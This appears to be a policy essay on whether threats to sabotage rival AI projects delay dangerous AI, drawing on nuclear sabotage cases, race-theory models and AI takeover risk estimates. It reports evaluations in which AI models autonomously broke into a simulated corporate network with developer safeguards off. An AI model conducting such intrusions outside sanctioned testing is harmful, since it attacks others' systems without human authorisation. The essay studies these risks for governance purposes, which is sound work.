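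An early line, drawn at the construction of a data centre, would give a watching state months more warning than one drawn at the start of training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures on construction times. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and the fastest that anyone has completed a frontier site is about four months.

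Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for MIRI, explain why the time matters. They call the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level its breakout time. A sabotage regime can be stable only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Better monitoring shortens the time needed to detect a breakout, and better means of sabotage shorten the time needed to stop it. Dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, lengthens the breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if existing chips and their supply chain were gone, while one that kept its chips might break out quickly. Barnett and Scher also want an escalation ladder without large jumps in severity and with clear ways to back down. They worry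 that sabotage could stop working over time as each side repairs the weaknesses the other has exploited.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months during a pause, so cheating gets faster the longer the pause lasts. A follower that broke the pause on its first day would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. It would need 8.6 months if it broke the pause after one year, and 5.7 months after two years. At two years, the leader's spies would therefore have about half as long to discover the cheating. A limit on the chips themselves would remove the growth that causes this.

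Better algorithms would still weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring the run. A single breakthrough can reduce the computation by more than that yearly factor. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning some AI research. But a few people with a new idea are much harder to detect than a data centre, so the problem of monitoring partly returns.

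States may also have to move the line before AI systems can automate AI research. Barnett and Scher warn that after that point, even a country with few chips might break out quickly. States might then have to delete the systems, and proving that they had would be hard. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before this point, partly because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

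An earlier line would probably strengthen the slowing effect if states enforced it. For example, a targeted project might need three months to reach superintelligence after starting a recursion, or 12 months if it spent nine of them on safety tests. Once the project crossed the line, its rival might have a 5% chance each month of permanently disabling it.

| Where the line is | Chance of finishing without the tests | Chance of finishing with the tests |
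|---|---|---|
| At the start of the recursion | 86% | 54% |
| Two years earlier, at construction | 25% | 16% |

With the early line, far fewer projects finish, and more governments would decide not to begin. But skipping the tests still makes success about 1.6 times as likely, the same as with the late line, so a government that begins anyway has just as much reason to hurry at the end. The early line therefore reduces the risk mainly by stopping projects and does little to make the remaining ones more careful.

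Threatening data centres while they are still being built should make crises less dangerous, though. A government that fears an attack on a half-built data centre can't respond by immediately starting recursive AI self-improvement there. The two sides would have months to talk, and a mistaken attack would destroy a building rather than interrupt a dangerous system that its developers were struggling to control.

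Some of the rushing would shift to other stages. Governments that expected a limit on chips might buy as many as they could before it took effect. Others might spread their chips over small sites and work harder on algorithms that need fewer chips, which would make their projects harder to monitor. If the limit later collapsed, those algorithms could make the race that followed faster than the one before the limit.

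The main weakness of the threats is that the state making them may not be willing to attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unthinkable, and this is even more true when a data centre might only ever serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a limit set early also asks the target to give up far more, including useful AI that nobody considers dangerous, which Abecassis accepts as a drawback of the fix. The target would therefore resist harder, and the threatening state would have less proof of danger to justify an attack. These problems shrink if both governments already want a limit and need a way to punish cheating. But if one government imposes the limit on the other, the target may well conclude that the threat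 is a bluff and keep building.

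## How much delay sabotage buys, and what the delay is worth

There is no publicly documented case of a government sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which also depended on a few expensive sites and on equipment that was hard to replace. The comparison is limited because an AI model, unlike a reactor, is a file that its developer can copy. Still, the nuclear cases give some idea of how much time attackers gained and what their targets did with it.

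### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor in Iraq, before it began operating. Israeli agents had already sabotaged the reactor cores in 1979 at a factory near Toulouse, but the project continued. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the air raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. But the political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that the raid caused no substantial delay.

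Estimates of the delay can differ so widely because they depend on how soon Iraq would have had a bomb if Israel had done nothing. A bomb needs at least about 5 kg of plutonium, and estimates of how much the reactor could make in a year ranged from 1 kg to 25 kg. The highest estimate comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote what Reiter considers the best defence of the raid.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
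|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

All of these assume that nobody stopped Iraq from diverting the plutonium. French technicians worked at the site every day, and collecting enough for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Reiter expects someone would have noticed and France would have stopped supplying fuel. In that case the reactor would never have produced a bomb, and destroying it delayed very little.

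Iraq responded to the raid by expanding its nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein had imprisoned the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979. Three months after the raid, he brought Jafar back to work on a secret weapons programme, which Jafar eventually ran. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while building enrichment equipment where they weren't looking. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories.

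Some of this evidence is shaky. Reiter relies partly on the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose co-author later accused him of exaggerating. Hamza is also the source for the claim that Saddam ordered a bomb as early as 1979. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme until the raid triggered one. According to the National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Braut-Hegghammer found that the earlier nuclear effort was basically drifting.

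The raid did force Iraq onto a slower route. Without the reactor it had to enrich uranium, and by August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected these to be ready in 1993 or 1994. Tamsett credits the raid for Iraq having no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would have had no bomb by then anyway, because its scientists hadn't solved several other problems, such as making the explosive lenses that set off the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the new route was harder but says Iraq still reached the threshold of a nuclear capability within a decade.

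If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid slowed the work but made a bomb more likely. In the arithmetic used for AI projects, it would have raised *q*, the chance that the target builds the dangerous technology. An attack on an AI project could also raise *q* if the target government had not yet decided to race. It would provoke less extra effort from a government that was already spending everything it could.

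### Stuxnet and the repeated attacks on Iran

Stuxnet was a computer worm, probably built by the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concludes from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iranian centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such large numbers, and the worm was a possible cause. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, so Iran replaced about 11.5% of them.

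A loss of that size doesn't delay a programme by much. If every centrifuge contributed equally and Iran took six months to replace the broken ones, it lost about three weeks of production. If replacing them took a year, the loss was about six weeks. The true loss could be higher, because engineers may have stopped healthy machines while they looked for the fault, or lower, because many of the installed machines weren't yet enriching uranium.

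Experts disagree about whether Stuxnet's effect was small or close to nothing. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported a second analysis by Albright and colleagues, who called the effect significant but found that Iran had kept stockpiling enriched uranium. The Cato Institute notes that the stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet achieved a temporary slowdown at best. Growth alone doesn't prove that the worm failed, since the stockpile might have grown even faster without it. But the worm did little to stop Iran if the stockpile still grew almost tenfold in five years.

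The most sceptical assessment, Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), calls the evidence of damage from Stuxnet circumstantial and inconclusive. It found that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) explains that the worm revealed weaknesses that Iran might not otherwise have found, which Iran could then repair. A mild cyberattack on an AI company might help the company in the same way.

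Later attacks did more damage. An explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened plant for assembling centrifuges, and another in April 2021 cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges there, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Two days after the second explosion, Iran responded by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before.

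In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which left the attackers with less information about the programme than before. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of some 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

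The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, before anyone could see how long Iran would take to recover from the earlier attacks. The new attacks fit a pattern in which each attack gained some time and was followed by another. Iran had still not built a bomb when that war began, so repeated sabotage may have achieved more than any single attack did. But Iran's leaders also seemed unsure whether they wanted a bomb, and for several years a nuclear agreement limited what they could do.

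### What sixteen attacks have in common

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found some evidence that peacetime attacks had delayed the target's programme, though only modestly. Wartime attacks were less successful, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Sixteen cases are too few for a reliable average. Attackers also presumably chose targets they thought they could destroy, so the results for an arbitrary target would probably be worse.

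Timing mattered most. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a nuclear bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law. The same problem would arise with AI if states followed MIRI's proposal to threaten data centres still under construction.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, and may struggle to find new suppliers. A state that already makes its own nuclear fuel can rebuild sooner, and the people who built the programme will press to restore it. For programmes between these stages, the results are mixed. The brief offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, and Iraq fits it poorly, since its weapons effort had hardly begun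 before the raid set it going.

On this scale both the United States and China are advanced. Each has several companies that can train powerful models, thousands of experienced engineers, and political and business leaders who have staked a great deal on AI. An attack on either would therefore resemble an attack on Iran more than one on a country that has barely started. But the attacker could have an advantage if the target depends on foreign companies for its best chips, because the target could be unable to buy replacements. France similarly made the damage to Osirak permanent by declining to rebuild it, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay.

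### Threats that never became attacks

These cases are evidence about attacks, and threats may work differently. If a threat persuades 20% of governments to give up their projects, and attacks then disable a quarter of the remaining projects, the two together cut the number of finished projects by 40%. The history of bombed reactors can help estimate the share of projects that attacks disable, but it provides almost no evidence about the share that governments give up under threat, because those projects are never bombed.

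Researchers looking for successful threats would have to study programmes that rivals could have attacked but didn't. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys countries that considered bombing nuclear facilities as well as those that did, and finds that such attacks are relatively rare. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This case is discouraging for a strategy aimed at a large power, but it isn't a clean test of threats, because Washington never made a clear one that Beijing could have complied with.

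Iran is more informative. It lived with open Israeli and American threats for about two decades without building a bomb, which is roughly what we would expect if the threats worked. During the same years it built the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, which the United States could damage in 2025 only with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. The threats may well have helped to keep Iran from building a bomb while also making its programme harder to stop if it ever tried to build one. According to the Belfer Center brief, fear of another attack may discourage a country's leaders from seeking a weapon, or it may convince them that they need one.

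Governments also learn from attacks on others. Reiter reports that Iraq, North Korea and Iran all dispersed and concealed their facilities after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Threats can slow a programme even if nobody carries them out, because digging tunnels and running several small plants instead of one large one takes time and money. But these defences also make each later attack less effective. The first state to sabotage an AI project might therefore gain more time than any that tried it later, even against a different target.

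### Why AI projects break easily and recover quickly

Training a large AI model takes many thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. A failure in the power supply, cooling or network can halt them all. This adds to the weaknesses MAIM's supporters point to: the size of the data centres and the fragile supply of chips.

Chips and cables often fail without sabotage, so developers already plan for interruptions. During a training run they regularly save copies of the unfinished model, and after a failure they restart from the latest one. They can also keep copies elsewhere, along with copies of their software and finished models. If an attacker openly halts a run, the project may lose only the work done since the last copy was saved.

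Hidden sabotage is a poor warning, but it can cause a longer delay than open sabotage, because every copy of the model saved after the fault appeared may contain it too. If the engineers notice the fault after three weeks, they have to go back to a copy from before it appeared and repeat three weeks of work. They may also spend time checking whether other models have the same problem.

A project can more easily survive the loss of a building if it has other sites it can use. Suppose a company has ten equal data centres, four for research and six for serving customers, and an attack destroys two of the research sites. If the company can't move the work, research continues at half speed for the 12 months it takes to rebuild, and the company loses six months of research. If it can instead convert two customer sites to research within six weeks, it loses only three weeks. Customers get worse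 service and the company loses a lot of money, but the dangerous work is hardly delayed.

To prevent this, the attacker would have to destroy most of the company's sites, and probably some it could rent from other companies. That would be a much larger attack, with a greater risk of war. The table below shows roughly how the delay grows with the size of the loss. The construction times come from Epoch AI, the estimate for a blocked chip supply from Hendrycks and Khoja, and the estimate for the loss of the whole industry from Scher and colleagues.

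| What the project loses | How it recovers | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a training run | Restarts from a saved copy | Hours to weeks |
| One large data centre | Moves the work to another site | Weeks |
| One large data centre, with no spare | Builds a new one | 4 to 12 months |
| Its supply of new chips | Makes do with old ones and looks for other suppliers | Months or years |
| Its chips and the industry that makes them | Rebuilds the industry | Possibly a decade or more |

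The upper rows describe attacks that a state could carry out covertly, and these would mostly delay a rival by weeks. The option in the last row would require a treaty or a major war. Blocking the supply of chips is the most promising option in between, and the United States already does some of it openly through export controls. But a state that destroyed chip factories it buys from would also cut off its own supply.

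Even if lost knowledge is harder to replace than lost equipment, no small group of people is likely to be indispensable to AI development, because several competing companies in each country already know how to train AI models. Reiter raises the possibility that Israeli agents murdered an Egyptian and two Iraqi engineers who worked on Iraq's programme before 1981, but Iraq still expanded its staff many times over in the following decade.

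### Exercises and hacking tests

Some strategists have explored AI sabotage in tabletop exercises, where people play governments and companies and a referee decides what happens after each move. In the exercises Abecassis cites, the two sides sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but didn't stop it.

War games are weak evidence about the size of the delay, because the referee decides it. One referee might rule that a cyberattack delays a project by two months, and another might say two weeks. The games are a little more useful on whether states would choose sabotage at all, because the players make that choice themselves. But someone who agrees to spend a day pretending to be in a race to superintelligence is probably readier than most real officials to believe in one, and no player has to face an angry electorate or a nuclear alert.

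Tests of AI hacking offer firmer evidence on one part of the problem, which is how easily an attacker could get in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates AI models for the British government, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes results on a much harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no way in deliberately left by its designers.

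Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to build the network with support from a security company. Three OpenAI models tried to break into it without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
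| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. But the conditions favoured them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the developer's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. A leading AI company would have staff looking for intruders, and parts of its network might be much harder to enter.

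Even with those caveats, an attack that once needed a skilled team may soon need very little money or time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought AI might make large projects too secure to break into, but so far it seems to be helping attackers more. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

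The results for the three models also suggest that a small lead in AI could matter a lot for sabotage, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got in and its successor always did. If American models stay several months ahead of Chinese ones, there may be periods when the United States can break into Chinese projects and China can't do the same. MAIM would then not really be mutual, and the situation would be closer to the one-sided case, where a threat is more likely to raise the total risk. American companies would also have better models for defence, which would widen the gap.

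Breaking into a data centre's network doesn't guarantee a long delay, however, because the victim has saved copies, spare sites and engineers who know how to restart a run. The AISI tests suggest that frequent small attacks are more practical than before, but they don't measure how long a victim would need to recover, so they don't show that any single attack would cause a longer delay.

### From a delayed project to a delayed danger

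In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports this estimate and adds that the forecasting model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

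The difference is so large because Anthropic paused one training run but kept doing research. During the six weeks, its staff and existing AI models can keep looking for better methods to use in the next model. Similarly, an attacker who ruined six weeks of training but left the rest of the company working might delay the danger by only a few days.

Delays that slow the research itself matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period before a company may use each new model for AI research. The AI Futures Project's estimates for two lengths of waiting period are below.

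| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing one training run by six weeks thus delays the danger by far less than making every new model wait two weeks, because the waits recur and each one also slows the research behind the next model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They say the effect is no larger because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from one forecasting model, so neither is independent evidence for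 the other.

For a saboteur, this suggests that steady interference with a project's research would gain more time than one large attack on a training run. It would also be harder to keep up, because the target would learn from each incident, as Iran may have learned from Stuxnet. The estimates don't carry over exactly to sabotage, because a company that chooses to delay a training run can use the free chips for other research. An attack that destroys a lot of hardware takes away that option, so it should gain more than two or three days for every six weeks it delays a training run.

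Other projects also limit the gain. Suppose three projects would reach dangerous AI in 12, 15 and 18 months. If a rival delays the leader by a full year, to month 24, the second project gets there first, in month 15, so the danger arrives only three months later. To gain the whole year, the rival would also have to delay the second project by nine months and the third by six, and would probably have to slow its own project too.

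This can happen even if companies in the same country don't share their work. The United States has several developers near the frontier, and China has several more a few months behind. Attacking a single company makes sense mainly if that company is far ahead of the rest, or if the attacker cares more about who builds superintelligence than about when it is built. In the second case, the attack may be good strategy without making a catastrophe less likely.

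Even a short delay can matter if the danger is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A three-week loss barely mattered to Iran, which was years from a bomb. For a project ten months from an intelligence recursion, the same loss would extend the remaining time by about 7%, though that is still only three more weeks to make the system safer.

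### When extra time makes AI safer

Braut-Hegghammer asks of attacks on reactors, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" The question applies at least as much to AI. A reactor that starts up two years late is just as dangerous as one that starts on time. AI could become safer during a delay, but only if researchers learn something useful and the people building the most dangerous systems adopt it.

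Sabotage makes both conditions harder to meet. An attacked company will want its best engineers to repair the damage and find out how the intruders got in, and some of those engineers might otherwise have worked on safety. Researchers elsewhere can continue their safety work, but they need models similar to the ones they are worried about, and people running a project they fear will be sabotaged are unlikely to give outsiders access. If the researchers find a better method, staff at a secretive project may be slow to hear of it.

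Estimates of how much time safety research needs also differ. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Lifland would prefer that the United States pause AI research and try very hard to negotiate, and that it try to slow China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

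Past sabotage has gained little time. Stuxnet may have gained a few weeks. The Pentagon, which had an obvious interest in a high figure, claimed that the bombing of Iran in 2025 gained one to two years. If an attack delayed an AI project by that long and no other project took the lead, it would gain about as much time as Amodei hopes for and much less than Lifland thinks necessary.

Greenblatt's estimates give a rough value for such delays. If ten years of safety work reduced the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 7% at a steady proportional rate, each month would reduce the remaining risk by about 2%. The table applies that rate to delays of different lengths and shows how much rushing would have to increase the danger to cancel the benefit.

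| Delay in the arrival of dangerous AI | Reduction in risk | Rushing that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 weeks | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 6 months | 11% | 13% |
| 2 years | 38% | 61% |

So a delay of a few weeks helps only if the target reacts with almost no extra haste, while a delay of two years could make up for a good deal of it. These figures overstate the benefit of sabotage because they credit all of the improvement to time, while Greenblatt's lower estimate also assumes cooperation and a large research effort. But progress may not be steady. If researchers were about to make an important discovery, three weeks could be worth much more than 1.4%, though an attacker couldn't count on that.

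A pause shortly before an intelligence recursion could allow more safety work than a pause of the same length today, because researchers would have more capable AI systems to study and to help them. But an attack at that stage is the most likely to panic a government into starting the recursion, and the nuclear record suggests that late attacks gain the least time.

Governments could also use a delay to negotiate, and Iran's programme is a more encouraging example in this respect. Its enriched uranium stockpile kept growing for years after Stuxnet. In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of the programme while talks continued, and the full agreement in 2015 limited the stockpile to 300 kg, less than a twentieth of what it had been in 2013. Sanctions did much to bring Iran into negotiations, and fear of attack may have helped. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began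 to exceed its limits the following year.

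## Whether a threatened project takes less care over safety

Sabotage may gain only a few weeks, so whether threats lower or raise the risk depends heavily on how much care a threatened project gives up. Nobody can measure this directly yet, because no frontier AI project is publicly known to have worked for long under threats aimed at its research. The indirect evidence comes mostly from mathematical models of technology races, along with one laboratory experiment and the behavior of AI companies, which compete hard but mostly don't expect their rivals to attack them.

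### How a close race wears away caution

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a care level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

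If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a care level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. When *μ* is 1, two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) take half the possible care, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Two teams that are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5) take full care, and the chance of disaster is zero.

The table shows a surprising result about information, giving the chance of disaster for two bitter enemies. A higher *μ* means that ability matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

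| *μ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0 | 15% | 30% |

Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win them the race, so they are reluctant to do it. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When each team knows both capabilities, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close behind. If teams are less hostile, knowing each other's capabilities can still lower the risk. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when teams know each other's capabilities and 56% when each knows only its own.

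The teams in this model can't sabotage each other, so any conclusion about threats has to be inferred from it. A state that threatens sabotage has to watch its rival closely, and in the model, knowing a rival's capabilities raises the risk of disaster between bitter enemies. MAIM also directs sabotage at the leader, which narrows the lead. When bitter enemies know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of care equals its lead, so a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If sabotage halves the lead and the leader carries on, the chance rises to 70%. Sabotaging the follower would widen the lead and let the leader take more care.

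Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead is worth. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gains more. Learning about a rival has two opposite effects: states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close drop their precautions. In the example that the paper plots, open information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6.

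This model also leaves out sabotage, and a threat of sabotage could plausibly make a race more or less decisive. If the first state to finish can block an attack, as Mazarr argues, finishing slightly sooner might decide the outcome. But if cyberattacks and spoiled training runs keep delaying both sides at random, luck matters more and a state gains less by skipping a month of tests.

The paper's historical cases offer some evidence that a state hiding from its enemies doesn't need to hurry, at least if nobody is close behind. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa risked isolation or retaliation if anyone discovered its nuclear weapons programme, so it put secrecy ahead of speed. It had built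 six weapons by 1990, and no rival raced to match a programme whose scale it didn't know. But these cases show how fast states built weapons, which is weaker evidence about how carefully they built them.

Hostility can also change how much risk a lagging state will take. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Threats to bomb each other's data centres might make rivals too hostile to stay this cautious, though this is an inference from the paper's result.

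### Adding sabotage to the race

Extending Armstrong and colleagues' model to cover sabotage requires the further assumption that a team whose project is destroyed is as badly off as one that lost the race. The table shows the results for two teams that are bitter enemies, when neither knows its own capability or its rival's and *μ* is 1.5. Only the first row comes from the original model, and the others are inferences.

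| Threat to the team that is about to win | Chance it completes its AI | Chance a completed AI causes a disaster | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| A 25% chance of sabotage, however careful the team is | 75% | 25% | 19% |
| A chance of sabotage that rises with care, from zero to 50% | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| A chance of sabotage that falls with care, from 25% to zero | 98% | 7% | 7% |

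In the second row, sabotage reduces a team's gain from winning and its loss from taking risks by the same proportion, so the team is as careful as before. In the third row, safety tests leave a project exposed to sabotage for longer, so each team cuts its care from 0.75 to 0.5. Sabotage still stops a quarter of projects, but the overall risk rises by half. In the last row, the rival punishes carelessness, and even a fairly weak threat makes both teams take great care.

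The third kind of threat can also lower the risk. If *μ* is only 0.5, projects take so little care that the risk is 75% without any threat, and the same exposure to sabotage lowers it to about 70%. An ordinary sabotage threat is probably closer to the third row than the fourth, because a rival may not be able to see how careful a project is.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game that includes sabotage. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but when the game is played for a single round, the stable outcome is that both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while adding the cumulative risks of misuse and misaligned AI could make cooperation possible. The game suggests that states may sabotage each other even if nobody adopts MAIM.

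### When the fear of disaster restrains a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the fear of a shared disaster does not slow a race. Let *I* be the cost of deploying an AI, π the chance that it is safe and *D* the cost of a disaster, and suppose the winner takes everything. A state deploys once the AI is worth more than *I*/π, which does not depend on *D*, but the risk is worth taking only if the AI is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 10, π is 50% and *D* is 100, these thresholds are 20 and 120. The paper calls the range between them the "suicide region", because states there deploy an AI even though they expect to lose by it.

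A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys does restrain it. The paper proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without a safety certificate. In the example, a penalty of 40 for an unsafe AI would raise the lower threshold from 20 to 60. The model doesn't include sabotage, but a sabotage threat should work like this penalty only if it spares projects that can show they are safe. If sabotage stopped half of all projects, safe or not, the threshold would rise only to 40, and a state that valued AI in the hundreds would still go ahead.

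Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result because the competitors in their model can respond to each other. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances independently at a steady pace. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger beyond that point is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and perpetual racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is stable. Fear of a disaster restrains these firms because one that slows down can expect its rival to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

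In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, each firm keeps to a slower pace because its rival would otherwise start racing again. They mention MAIM only as related work, so applying their analysis to sabotage is an inference. A threat of sabotage would punish cheating more severely, which should make a slowdown easier to sustain. But it would also give both sides a reason to hide their work, and hiding increases the gain from cheating. If firms doing safety research advance at half of full speed, one that races undetected for six months gains a three-month lead before its rival can react. At moderate levels of danger, a long enough delay in detection makes the slower pace impossible to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

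An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds firms' suspicion that a rival might never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until a disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or never stop. Faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm would rather wait and see whether the other stops. This model doesn't include sabotage either. A threat to bomb a data centre might destroy any existing trust, or it might convince the target that the threatening state really fears superintelligence.

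Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would choose a moratorium. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. According to the paper's formulas, a state whose rival pauses will also pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the rival races, the threshold rises to 8.9 times. Between those figures, each state will pause if and only if the other does.

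This model also leaves out sabotage, but adding it would strengthen the case for threats. If a state that paused could still stop a racing rival's project 30% of the time, the rival would do better by pausing too, even if it did not fear a catastrophe. However, the model can't show whether threats make a project rush, because every state that races takes the same 15% risk however frightened it is.

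### How people behave when they fall behind

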